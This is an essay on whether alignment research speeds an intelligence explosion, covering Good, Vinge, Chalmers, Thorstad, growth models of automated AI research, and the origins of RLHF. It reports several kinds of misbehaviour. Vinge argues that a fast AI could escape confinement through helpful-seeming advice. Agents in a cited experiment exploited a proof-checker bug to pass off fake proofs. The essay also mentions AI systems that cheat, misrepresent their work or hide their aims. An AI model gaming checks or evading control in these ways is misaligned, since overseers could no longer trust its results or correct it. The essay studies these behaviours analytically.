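# Does aligning AI systems bring a technological singularity closer?

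## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines smarter than people drive change too fast for people to predict. Most writers who expect one think it will come through an intelligence explosion, in which AI ability grows faster and faster because AI systems are improving AI systems. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Some researchers think this work brings the explosion closer, because a system that does what people want is more useful, more profitable and better at AI research. Others reply that the effect on speed is small, or that a lower chance of catastrophe justifies it.

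Both sides assume some version of the singularity hypothesis, but the versions differ considerably. The best-known early version already included alignment.

### Good's argument and its condition

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever had to make. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the year 2000, but no one did.

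The first step of the argument follows from the definition. A machine that outdoes people at everything intellectual outdoes them at design, and since people designed it, it can design something better than itself. The second step needs more support because it compares one machine with another, and the definition doesn't guarantee that the cleverer machine is also the better designer, or that its improvements are as large as the earlier ones. Good asserted this step with the word "unquestionably" rather than arguing for it.

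He also attached a condition that people sometimes omit when they quote the passage. Burden and colleagues (2023) quote the full sentence in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human survival. The machine is the last necessary invention provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Read strictly, the condition applies only to the conclusion that no further inventions would be necessary. A machine that was not docile could still design its successors, but people would still have to invent at least a way of controlling it. The condition is also slightly circular, because Good expected the machine to supply the method of control, and a machine that supplies it on request is already cooperating.

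Good's earlier versions tie alignment to the explosion more closely than his famous one does. In the report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) pictured people using a good enough machine to design a better one. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the cost, and then one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far cheaper one.

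In both stories the loop starts with a request. A machine that ignored the request would not start the loop unless it had its own reasons to build successors. So some degree of alignment may be needed for the explosion to happen at all, as well as for it to go well.

### Vinge's essay: a runaway and a horizon

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) adopted Good's idea of a runaway growth in machine intelligence but not Good's hope that the machine would be docile. Vinge told a NASA symposium that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

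Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Someone might build a computer that was "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman mind. The link between person and computer might grow so close that the user could be considered superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend largely on hardware. Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how the prediction could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1993 might have fallen short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work it depended on.

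Vinge called the event a singularity because it is a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected such a break by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can test them against the world, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the same kind of experiment at much higher speed would be to people as people are to animals, so people would have no good way to forecast what would happen once such machines existed.

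This claim about prediction and Good's claim about ability could each be true without the other. Vinge quoted the physicist Stanislaw Ulam's report of a conversation with John von Neumann about an approaching singularity in human affairs. Von Neumann seems to have meant that ordinary technical progress would accelerate until human life could not go on as before. That would make the future unpredictable without any superhuman machine. Conversely, AI systems might improve AI systems at a pace that people could forecast, and explain their results clearly enough for people to follow. The future would then remain partly predictable even as ability grew explosively.

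Alignment work that makes an AI system a better research assistant might hasten an intelligence explosion, while a system that truthfully reports what it is doing and what it expects to find would let people predict developments for longer. Whether alignment brings "the singularity" closer may therefore depend on whether the term means an intelligence explosion or the point at which people can no longer predict what happens. The intelligence explosion is easier to reason about, and most of the later argument concerns it.

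Vinge also thought physically confining an AI was hopeless, because a mind that ran a million times faster than its keepers would, over years of its own time, find some helpful-looking advice that happened to set it free. He thought building rules into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted machine, and competition would favour the unrestricted one. Researchers now call such a loss of capability, money or time an alignment tax. If Vinge was right about its size, alignment slows whoever practises it and changes little for everyone else. The opposing view is that an aligned system is more useful, in which case competition would favour the aligned one.

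### Chalmers's version

Vinge relied on a hardware trend and an analogy. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to state the argument so that an opponent could see exactly which premise to deny. His terms are AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

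1. There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. Given AI, AI+ will follow (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. Given AI+, AI++ will follow (soon after, absent defeaters).

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. Chalmers deliberately keeps these qualifiers loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though he thought "within years" was not unreasonable for the later steps. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He names disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

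He offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on how the first human-level AI is made. If its makers use an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve, then improving that method yields AI+. Machine learning is probably extendible, but brain emulation is not, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

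The third premise is Good's explosion. It depends on an assumption that Good left out and Chalmers made explicit as the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers also gives an example of how the thesis might fail, in which the gains halve each time, so that 10% is followed by 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is still better than its maker, so this case is also consistent with Good's argument as he wrote it, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many generations pass.

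Chalmers lists two other ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or intelligence and design ability may not go together. He therefore needs the thesis to hold only for some class of systems that people can build, and only for enough steps to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. He also shows how to make the argument without the word "intelligence". It then requires some capacity that amplifies itself, such as the ability to write programs, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first.

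That last requirement limits the argument, because an explosion in programming ability would raise other abilities only to the extent that they correlate with it. Chalmers expected the correlation to be stronger for calculation than for wisdom. His argument doesn't imply that a machine's concern for its users would also increase.

Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. If processor speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers run on those processors, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Physical limits rule out infinitely many doublings, but Chalmers argues that a process that stopped at those limits might still go far beyond human thought.

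### Thorstad's objection

The singularity hypothesis, as the philosopher David Thorstad states it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), requires growth in machine intelligence that keeps accelerating over several orders of magnitude. In one model he cites, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad disputes the assumption of accelerating growth, but grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come close to the human level.

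Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality was Alan Turing. He suggested that the difference in design capacity between Turing and an average human was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human would have designed nothing important. Thorstad's central objection is that this is local evidence for a global claim. At best, the example shows that at one moment early in the history of computing, a slightly more capable designer produced a much more capable design. Nobody doubts that such moments occurred, but the hypothesis requires the relation to hold through a long series of later steps, and discoveries come easiest in a field's first years.

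He uses human population as a warning example. It grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity in 2026. Instead, the growth rate fell, and the United Nations projection he cites shows population leveling off near 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad adds reasons to expect the same of machine intelligence. Good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because firms added more people and money. A single obstacle can also hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm speed up without limit and the rest stay at the same speed, the algorithm ends up at most ten times faster. Energy, capital and the size of atoms also set limits. And in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power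 has brought only linear gains in performance. Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not supplied the extraordinary evidence it requires.

His second complaint about the Turing example is that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design capacity. Some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. It also isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

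### What can be said in reply

Chalmers answers part of this by limiting his claim to a hundred steps. He does not need a law that holds everywhere, so evidence that growth must eventually end does not refute him. The main difficulty remains, because one observation is also weak support for a hundred steps. A defender would do better to look for newer observations. Burden and colleagues describe GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that writes code from a description of what the code should do. Such a system has some design capacity, which answers Thorstad's doubt about Turing's machines, but it is still a local observation.

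Other replies appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, in comments on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper. One commenter pointed out that standard models of economic growth predict accelerating growth even when ideas get harder to find, provided that AI can do most kinds of work and the proceeds can buy more AI workers. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out accelerating growth, which depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to make up for them. This seems right, and it is the most useful of the replies because it turns a philosophical dispute into one about quantities that people can try to measure. Another commenter objected that a fast-growing economy is not the same as a machine able to overpower everyone, which also seems right.

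On bottlenecks, the commenters said that the inputs to AI research can substitute for one another. A laboratory short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. Thorstad's arithmetic about the slowest step holds only where that step has no substitute. Neither side has offered much evidence about how often that is the case.

One commenter also asked what evidence Thorstad would accept, short of an explosion already under way. The objection is partly fair, because all evidence about growth comes from steps already taken, so nobody could provide direct evidence about later steps in advance. But Thorstad can fairly ask for a mechanism, some reason to think that the conditions behind past growth will persist, and restating the hypothesis doesn't provide one.

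The most important reply for alignment is that Thorstad argues against a larger increase in intelligence than it might take to endanger people. He allows that falling research productivity may be no great threat to progress "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His case is much stronger against machines many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people than against a short burst in which AI systems pass human researchers and go some way further before returns diminish. Such a burst could still be too fast for people to follow and could put them in danger. His objection is therefore a good reason to doubt Chalmers's AI++, but a weak reason to ignore how alignment affects the speed of AI research.

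### Three questions in place of one

Capability is what an AI system can do at its best, whatever its aims. Safety work includes alignment, testing for danger, and building safeguards against misuse. Two kinds of safety work often come up in arguments about speed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Interpretability is the study of which computations inside a trained model produce its behaviour.

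Alignment and capability are different properties, and in principle a system can have either without the other. But customers pay for both, because a capable system that doesn't do what they ask is worth little to them, as is an obedient one that can't do the job. Alignment work can therefore make capability more valuable, which is why the question arises of whether it brings a singularity closer.

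The question itself runs together three others, and Chalmers's qualifiers help to separate them.

**Does alignment make the singularity come sooner?** This question is about the "before long" in the hypothesis, which refers to the wait until machines match human researchers. Alignment might shorten that wait by helping to make products that sell, which would bring money into the field, or it might lengthen the wait by drawing people away from capability work.

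**Does alignment make takeoff faster once it starts?** Takeoff is the period between AI that matches human researchers and AI that far exceeds them, which Chalmers describes as "soon after". Its length depends partly on how much research people are willing to hand over to AI systems, and they will hand over more to systems they trust. An alignment method could greatly affect the length of takeoff without affecting when it starts, for instance if nobody had a use for the method until machines did most of the research.

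Alignment could make a singularity more likely by weakening two "defeaters", or conditions that would prevent one. The first is disinclination, where a machine could do AI research but would not, and alignment removes it. The second is active prevention, such as the public banning the research after a bad accident, and alignment makes such an accident less likely. Vinge would have expected this second effect to be small, because he thought each advance brings such a large advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. If Thorstad is right about growth, alignment cannot produce the full explosion, though it might still speed up ordinary progress.

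Alignment research could bring a singularity closer in one sense but not in another. For example, it might delay the arrival of human-level machines by a year, but shorten the takeoff that follows and make a takeoff more likely. Someone who reports only the delay will therefore reach the opposite conclusion from someone who reports only the shorter takeoff.

None of the three answers settles whether catastrophe becomes more likely. If catastrophe means loss of human control over AI, an early singularity with machines that accept correction could be safer than a late one with machines that do not. If it means mass harm that people cause with the help of AI, alignment may not prevent it. Burden and colleagues define a system as aligned when it behaves according to the values of some particular person, institution or larger group, whether or not those values are decent. Grey and Segerie (2025),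 in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, separate misuse from misalignment because a system can work exactly as its designers intended while its user is trying to make a biological weapon.

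## When AI research would sustain itself, and where alignment enters

Whether AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion depends on two opposing effects. Better AI systems do more research, which speeds up progress, but the easy discoveries run out, which slows it down. Chalmers and Thorstad argued about this largely in general terms. Economists model these effects with an equation, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply it to AI.

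### A growth equation for AI research

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own development: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue for looking at software first, because a company can put an improved system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. Most people who model an intelligence explosion therefore hold the stock of chips fixed and ask whether software progress alone could keep accelerating.

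The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain ordinary technological progress:

dA/dt = k · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, describes how much progress speeds up when labour increases. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays fixed, software keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

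Now suppose that AI systems do the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the substitution that several recent models share. The amount of AI labour is the computing power available multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. If computing power stays fixed, L rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = k · A^(1+λ−β)

Growth accelerates when the exponent on A is greater than 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Better software then adds research labour fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

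If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling of A takes 93% as long as the one before, since 2^(−0.1) is about 0.93. If the first doubling takes a year, then after ten doublings the software is about a thousand times better and the next doubling takes six months. The doubling times add up to about 15 years, at which point A reaches infinity. With the two values swapped, each doubling takes 107% as long as the last, so progress never stops but keeps slowing, and after ten doublings the next takes two years.

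These two futures look very similar at the start. The second doubling takes about 49 weeks in one and 56 in the other. Measurements of AI progress are far too noisy to detect that difference, so watching the first few steps would not settle which future is under way.

The condition λ > β serves much the same purpose as Chalmers's proportionality thesis. It also quantifies the reply to Thorstad that growth can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find.

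Ord cautions that if A measures efficiency, growth in A means more AI workers, not necessarily cleverer ones. He calls this a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also research how to make themselves more intelligent, but he thinks nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

### The share of AI research that people can use

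The equation has no term for alignment. The simplest way to add one is to set L = u·A, where u is the share of AI research output that people can use. This extension is an illustration, not a published result, but it shows which effects of alignment are large and which are small.

Some AI output is useless because the system wasn't capable enough, and some because it did something other than what people wanted, such as rigging a test or answering an easier question. Chan and colleagues list such behaviour among the weaknesses of current systems, which sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Alignment raises u by reducing the losses from this behaviour.

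With u included, the equation is:

dA/dt = k · u^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Suppose alignment work doubles u from 40% to 80%. With λ at 0.6, progress becomes 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast at every level of A. The 15 years in the example shrink to about 10. But the condition for acceleration is still λ > β, because u is not part of the exponent on A. If each doubling was taking longer than the last before the improvement, it still does afterwards. Raising u from 80% to 100% would add only another 14% to the speed.

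All this assumes that u stays the same as systems improve. It might not. Abler systems might find more ways to satisfy a test without doing the work, and people might find their results harder to check. Suppose u falls as A rises, in proportion to A^(−γ), where a larger γ means a faster fall. Research labour then grows only as fast as A^(1−γ), and the condition becomes:

λ(1−γ) > β

With γ at 0.2, each doubling of A cuts the usable share by 13%, and ten doublings cut it to a quarter of its starting value. In the first example, λ(1−γ) is then 0.48, below the β of 0.5, so there is no explosion. Any γ above one-sixth also prevents one. Alignment methods good enough to hold u steady would restore the explosion.

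A one-off improvement in alignment speeds everything up by a fixed factor, while alignment that keeps pace with ability can determine whether progress accelerates at all. Alignment can't produce acceleration on its own, because u is a share that cannot exceed 100%. If λ is below β even when people can use everything the systems produce, better alignment speeds up progress only temporarily.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, make the same connection without the algebra in *From AGI to ASI*. They discuss how AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, on the working assumption that someone will solve alignment well enough. But they add that difficulties with alignment may hold back capability to some degree, because people cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems in automated research.

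They also describe a problem that would make u fall, and they report an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues that illustrates it. To improve an AI system, developers need a way to tell whether it got better, and they increasingly rely on automated tests. A strong system under pressure to score well will find flaws in the test. In the experiment, a group of AI agents had to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents then used the same trick on problems that were still unsolved. Those "proofs" were worthless, although the agents were as able as before.

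Some agents in the same experiment objected by warning the others, trying to alert the organisers and staging a boycott. AI systems might therefore do some of the checking that people cannot keep up with, in which case u need not fall. Chan and colleagues are more pessimistic, noting that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. Both observations are relevant to γ, but neither measures it, and even its sign is uncertain.

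Misalignment may also not slow research much, because a system can be good enough for research and still be misaligned in ways that matter more. If it writes honest, working code but hides what it would do with more freedom, u stays high until the system's other aims interfere with the work. The slowdown that Genewein and colleagues describe comes only from failures that spoil the research itself.

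### The limit set by human checking

The discussion so far has assumed that AI does all the research. In practice people check some of it, and the time they need limits how fast research can go. If people must do 20% of the work at their own pace, research cannot go more than 5 times as fast as before, even if AI does the rest instantly. If they must do only 5%, the limit is 20 times. Thorstad used the same arithmetic for a process with one slow step.

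Alignment can change the size of the human share, since people check less when they have good reason to trust what they receive. How much time this saves depends on how fast the AI systems are:

| Speed at which AI does its part | Overall speed if people do 20% | Overall speed if people do 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times human speed | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 16.8 times |
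| Instantly | 5 times | 20 times |

If AI does its share of the research only twice as fast as people would, cutting the human share from 20% to 5% makes the research as a whole about 14% faster. If AI works a hundred times as fast as people, the same cut makes the research about three and a half times as fast. Alignment that reduces how much people must check AI's work would therefore do little to bring AI that matches human researchers sooner, but it could greatly shorten the takeoff after that.

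A company could also cut the checking without having solved alignment, just because a competitor had cut its own. It would gain the same speed at first, but more bad work would go into the next model. Ord warns that a single unaligned system in such a loop could deliberately corrupt every later system.

If humans must do a fixed share of the research, an explosion in the strict sense is ruled out, whether the speedup is limited to 5 times or 20 times. Once research labour stops growing, growth slows because ideas keep getting harder to find. But at 20 times the normal speed, a year's work takes less than three weeks, and Thorstad's objection leaves open a short burst of this kind.

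These limits assume that nothing can substitute for the human work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a more general formula. If people do a share h of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can achieve at most h^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people could do alone, where σ measures how well extra output on some tasks compensates for too little on others. At σ = 0 it can't compensate at all, and the limits are the 5 and 20 above. At 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline, they rise to about 62 and more than 2,000.

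The limit thus depends heavily on σ, whose value nobody knows well. Tadepalli allows it to range from 0 to 0.83. A low value seems more plausible for checking in particular. A laboratory with too few good experiments can run more mediocre ones, but many more unchecked results don't make up for failing to check the one that goes into the next model.

### Estimates of the returns to research

To find out whether the condition holds, researchers estimate the ratio of λ to β, which they call the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research put into it doubles. If r is above 1, a loop that AI runs by itself accelerates. In the first example above, r is 1.2.

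In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress considerably. Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4. Other estimates he collects are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Most of these are above 1, but several have ranges that extend below 1.

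Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also include Eth and Davidson, so their agreement with the Forethought paper is not independent confirmation.

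The tenfold figure depends on more than r. In the first example, where r is also 1.2, the pace takes more than 13 years to increase tenfold if the first doubling takes a year. For it to increase tenfold in a year and a half, the first doubling would have to take about six weeks. An r above 1 means progress accelerates, but the acceleration can still be slow enough for people to follow. The danger also depends on how fast research is already going when AI takes over the work.

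Chan and colleagues expect self-sustaining AI research to move fast. They estimate that once AI systems match top researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of millions of them. Genewein and colleagues use similar reasoning to answer Thorstad, who cites an eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity. They estimate that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together multiply effective computing power about tenfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after little more than a year. They add that this increases only the capacity for thinking, and that the researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

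That wait looks like the weakest point in the case for an explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. The limited data they cite suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion if the experiments needed to find better software must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it might if developers can learn enough from small experiments. They say they need more data to settle this, and they have little direct evidence about tasks that resist automation or about how long training takes.

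### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli objects that the standard equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. He therefore separates two ways AI systems improve. Capability, in his narrow sense, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

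An explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, because the slower of the two limits overall progress. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do become the limit. Improving only capability spreads the same computing power over more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimates that AI systems have become about 2.5 times more efficient each year at a fixed task, while the number of people doing AI research has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The ratio of the growth rates gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

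For capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a system has a 50% chance of completing. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on the distribution of task lengths in the work, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still did. Counting only the part of that growth due to better software, he gets returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

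He then drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In another 37% only the capability condition held, in 7% only the efficiency condition, and in 7% neither. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges himself and the data are poor. One source estimates that efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year and another only about 9% a year, although the lower figure leaves out improvements that work better at larger scale. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the draws, which is a firmer result.

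In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues also separate efficiency from capability. According to Tadepalli, they focus on directly measuring how strongly one quantity responds to another, while he derives those responses from a model of individual tasks. His approach needs more assumptions but makes better use of historical data.

Tadepalli's efficiency condition, λη > β, has the same form as λ(1−γ) > β. Here η is how fast efficiency rises with the level of technology, and a usable share that falls as systems improve has the same effect as a lower η. With returns of 1.07, the condition would fail if each doubling of software cut the usable share by about 5%, compared with about 28% for returns of 1.9. Alignment therefore matters most to whether an explosion happens if returns are close to 1, as in Tadepalli's central estimate.

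Alignment also affects capability in his sense, because a task that people don't dare hand over remains a human task. But the capability condition already held in 85% of his draws, so it is less often the obstacle. On his numbers, reducing wasted output would do more to make an explosion possible than persuading people to hand over more kinds of work. This is only an inference from his results, since he doesn't model alignment, and his efficiency data track the cost of reaching a fixed test score rather than the share of research that is usable.

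His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and limits on it could prevent an explosion that the model allows. It treats a system with better research judgement than any person as merely a more efficient one, so an explosion could happen even where the model rules it out.

### How short a round of improvement can be

In the growth equation, each improvement feeds back immediately, but real AI development happens in rounds. In each round, people and AI systems design a model, train it, test it and use it to help develop the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it affects which kinds of growth are possible.

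A mathematical singularity, in which A becomes infinite at a finite date, requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, so the rounds must get shorter quickly enough. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity, however much each round adds. If the rounds shrink slightly faster, a singularity is possible even when each round adds less than the one before, as long as the total gain still grows without limit.

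Each round of AI development takes some time. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, although developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch. Ord thinks the most likely course is that AI gradually takes over the research, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates until the rounds reach their minimum length. Growth would then settle into a steady exponential, much faster than today's, until ability approaches some ceiling. In that case, the singularity at 15 years in the first example would never happen, but the acceleration leading up to it still could.

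This gives alignment another way to affect speed. If people test each model before it helps build the next, testing is part of every round, and it could become the longest part as other steps get faster. A method that established in a day what now takes a month would shorten the minimum length of a round. A careful developer without such a method would have to accept slower rounds or test less.

Ord also weakens Thorstad's argument from the linear gains in chess. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord regards neither scale as obviously correct, so Thorstad can't use the chess example to show that returns are poor. Defenders of the explosion likewise can't prove that returns are good by pointing to a steep curve on some other scale.

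All these authors want better data, because so much depends on a few unknown quantities. Ord suggests that laboratories report their generation times, and Tadepalli wants better measurements of efficiency. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. They also want governments to develop ways to constrain an explosion and to prepare society for its effects. Tadepalli adds that a government that wants to prevent an explosion should target efficiency, since in his baseline reducing its returns by about 6% would be enough. It would help if companies also reported how much AI-produced research their staff discard, because a company could automate more of its research each month while discarding a growing share of what the AI produces.

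### Naam's case against a runaway

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026, in an essay for the economics writer Noah Smith's blog, that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to become superhuman in fields where it can check its own answers, such as formal mathematics, and eventually to improve itself without people. But he doubts that this self-improvement would keep accelerating without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he thinks diminishing returns would still apply.

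Much of Naam's evidence concerns how little AI systems do without help. OpenAI reported that its models completed internal research tasks without a person stepping in 86% of the time when the tasks would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. From a general index of AI ability, he calculates that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, should manage tasks of about four hours at that success rate, which is 16 times as long. The scenario *AI 2027* forecast about 11 hours by July 2026, or 44 times the 15 minutes. He also notes that Anthropic reported no research tasks that AI completed with full autonomy.

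Naam admits that the tasks at OpenAI differ from those behind the benchmarks, so the ratios are only a rough guide. Still, the large gap suggests that benchmarks overstate how much research AI could do alone.

Chan and colleagues partly agree. They say that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. The loop could be weak today and strong later, because its strength depends on how much of the work AI does, and that share is rising. Similarly, in the growth equation, how much AI contributes now affects when progress might take off, while λ and β determine whether it would then accelerate. Naam's ratios of 16 and 44 describe the present level, so they are better evidence that an explosion would come later than that it would never come.

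His remark that July's results resembled the average for the first seven months of the year is harder to answer. If the horizon for research tasks had doubled every 131 days, as it did in METR's tests, it would have been about one and a half times its seven-month average by July. Noisy data could hide a rise of that size, and as the models improved, staff may have given them harder tasks. But if the horizon for real research is growing much more slowly than the horizon for benchmark tasks, Tadepalli's estimate for capability is too high.

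Smith, introducing the essay, called himself agnostic. He thought that Naam's case rested on many assumptions and that the dispute might not matter much in practice, because AI would probably become strongly superhuman in most respects even without an explosion. That is a fair reply to anyone reassured by Naam's numbers, though it doesn't show that the numbers are wrong.

OpenAI's figures are also the closest thing here to a measurement of u, since they record the share of the models' research that was completed without a person stepping in. On the shortest tasks, that share was 86%. If better alignment had prevented all the remaining failures, and λ is 0.6, research of that kind would have gone about 9% faster. That is an upper limit, because some of the failures must have come from a lack of ability. The models needed help more often on longer tasks, so the possible gain is larger there,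 but without knowing why staff stepped in, nobody can say how much of it alignment could provide.

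## Human feedback training and the release of ChatGPT

If alignment makes a larger share of AI output usable, it may first speed up AI research by increasing sales, years before AI systems do much research themselves. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers who were worried about misaligned AI developed the method, OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and ChatGPT drew money and competitors into the field.

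Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, he published a defence of that work. He argued that the work had sped up AI only slightly, that others would have done it soon anyway, and that harder alignment methods depended on it. Several readers disagreed, and both sides gave numerical estimates for their claims, which is rare in this debate.

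### Why alignment researchers developed it

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes it repeat whatever earned more. By 2017 this had worked well where someone could write the reward down exactly, such as the score in an Atari game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks where nobody can do that, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. If an engineer writes a simple formula for a clean table, the robot will often score well on it without doing what anyone wanted. The paper linked this difficulty to the concern, which Bostrom and others had raised, that AI systems might pursue objectives that conflict with human values.

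People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't describe in a formula or demonstrate themselves. So Christiano and colleagues showed a person two video clips of the system, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the system trained on the predicted reward. As the system's behaviour changed, the person compared new clips of it.

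On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons came close to the results of training on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system matched or beat ordinary training on some games, but on one it never got past the first level. The researchers then taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour hard to capture in a formula, by comparing 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour.

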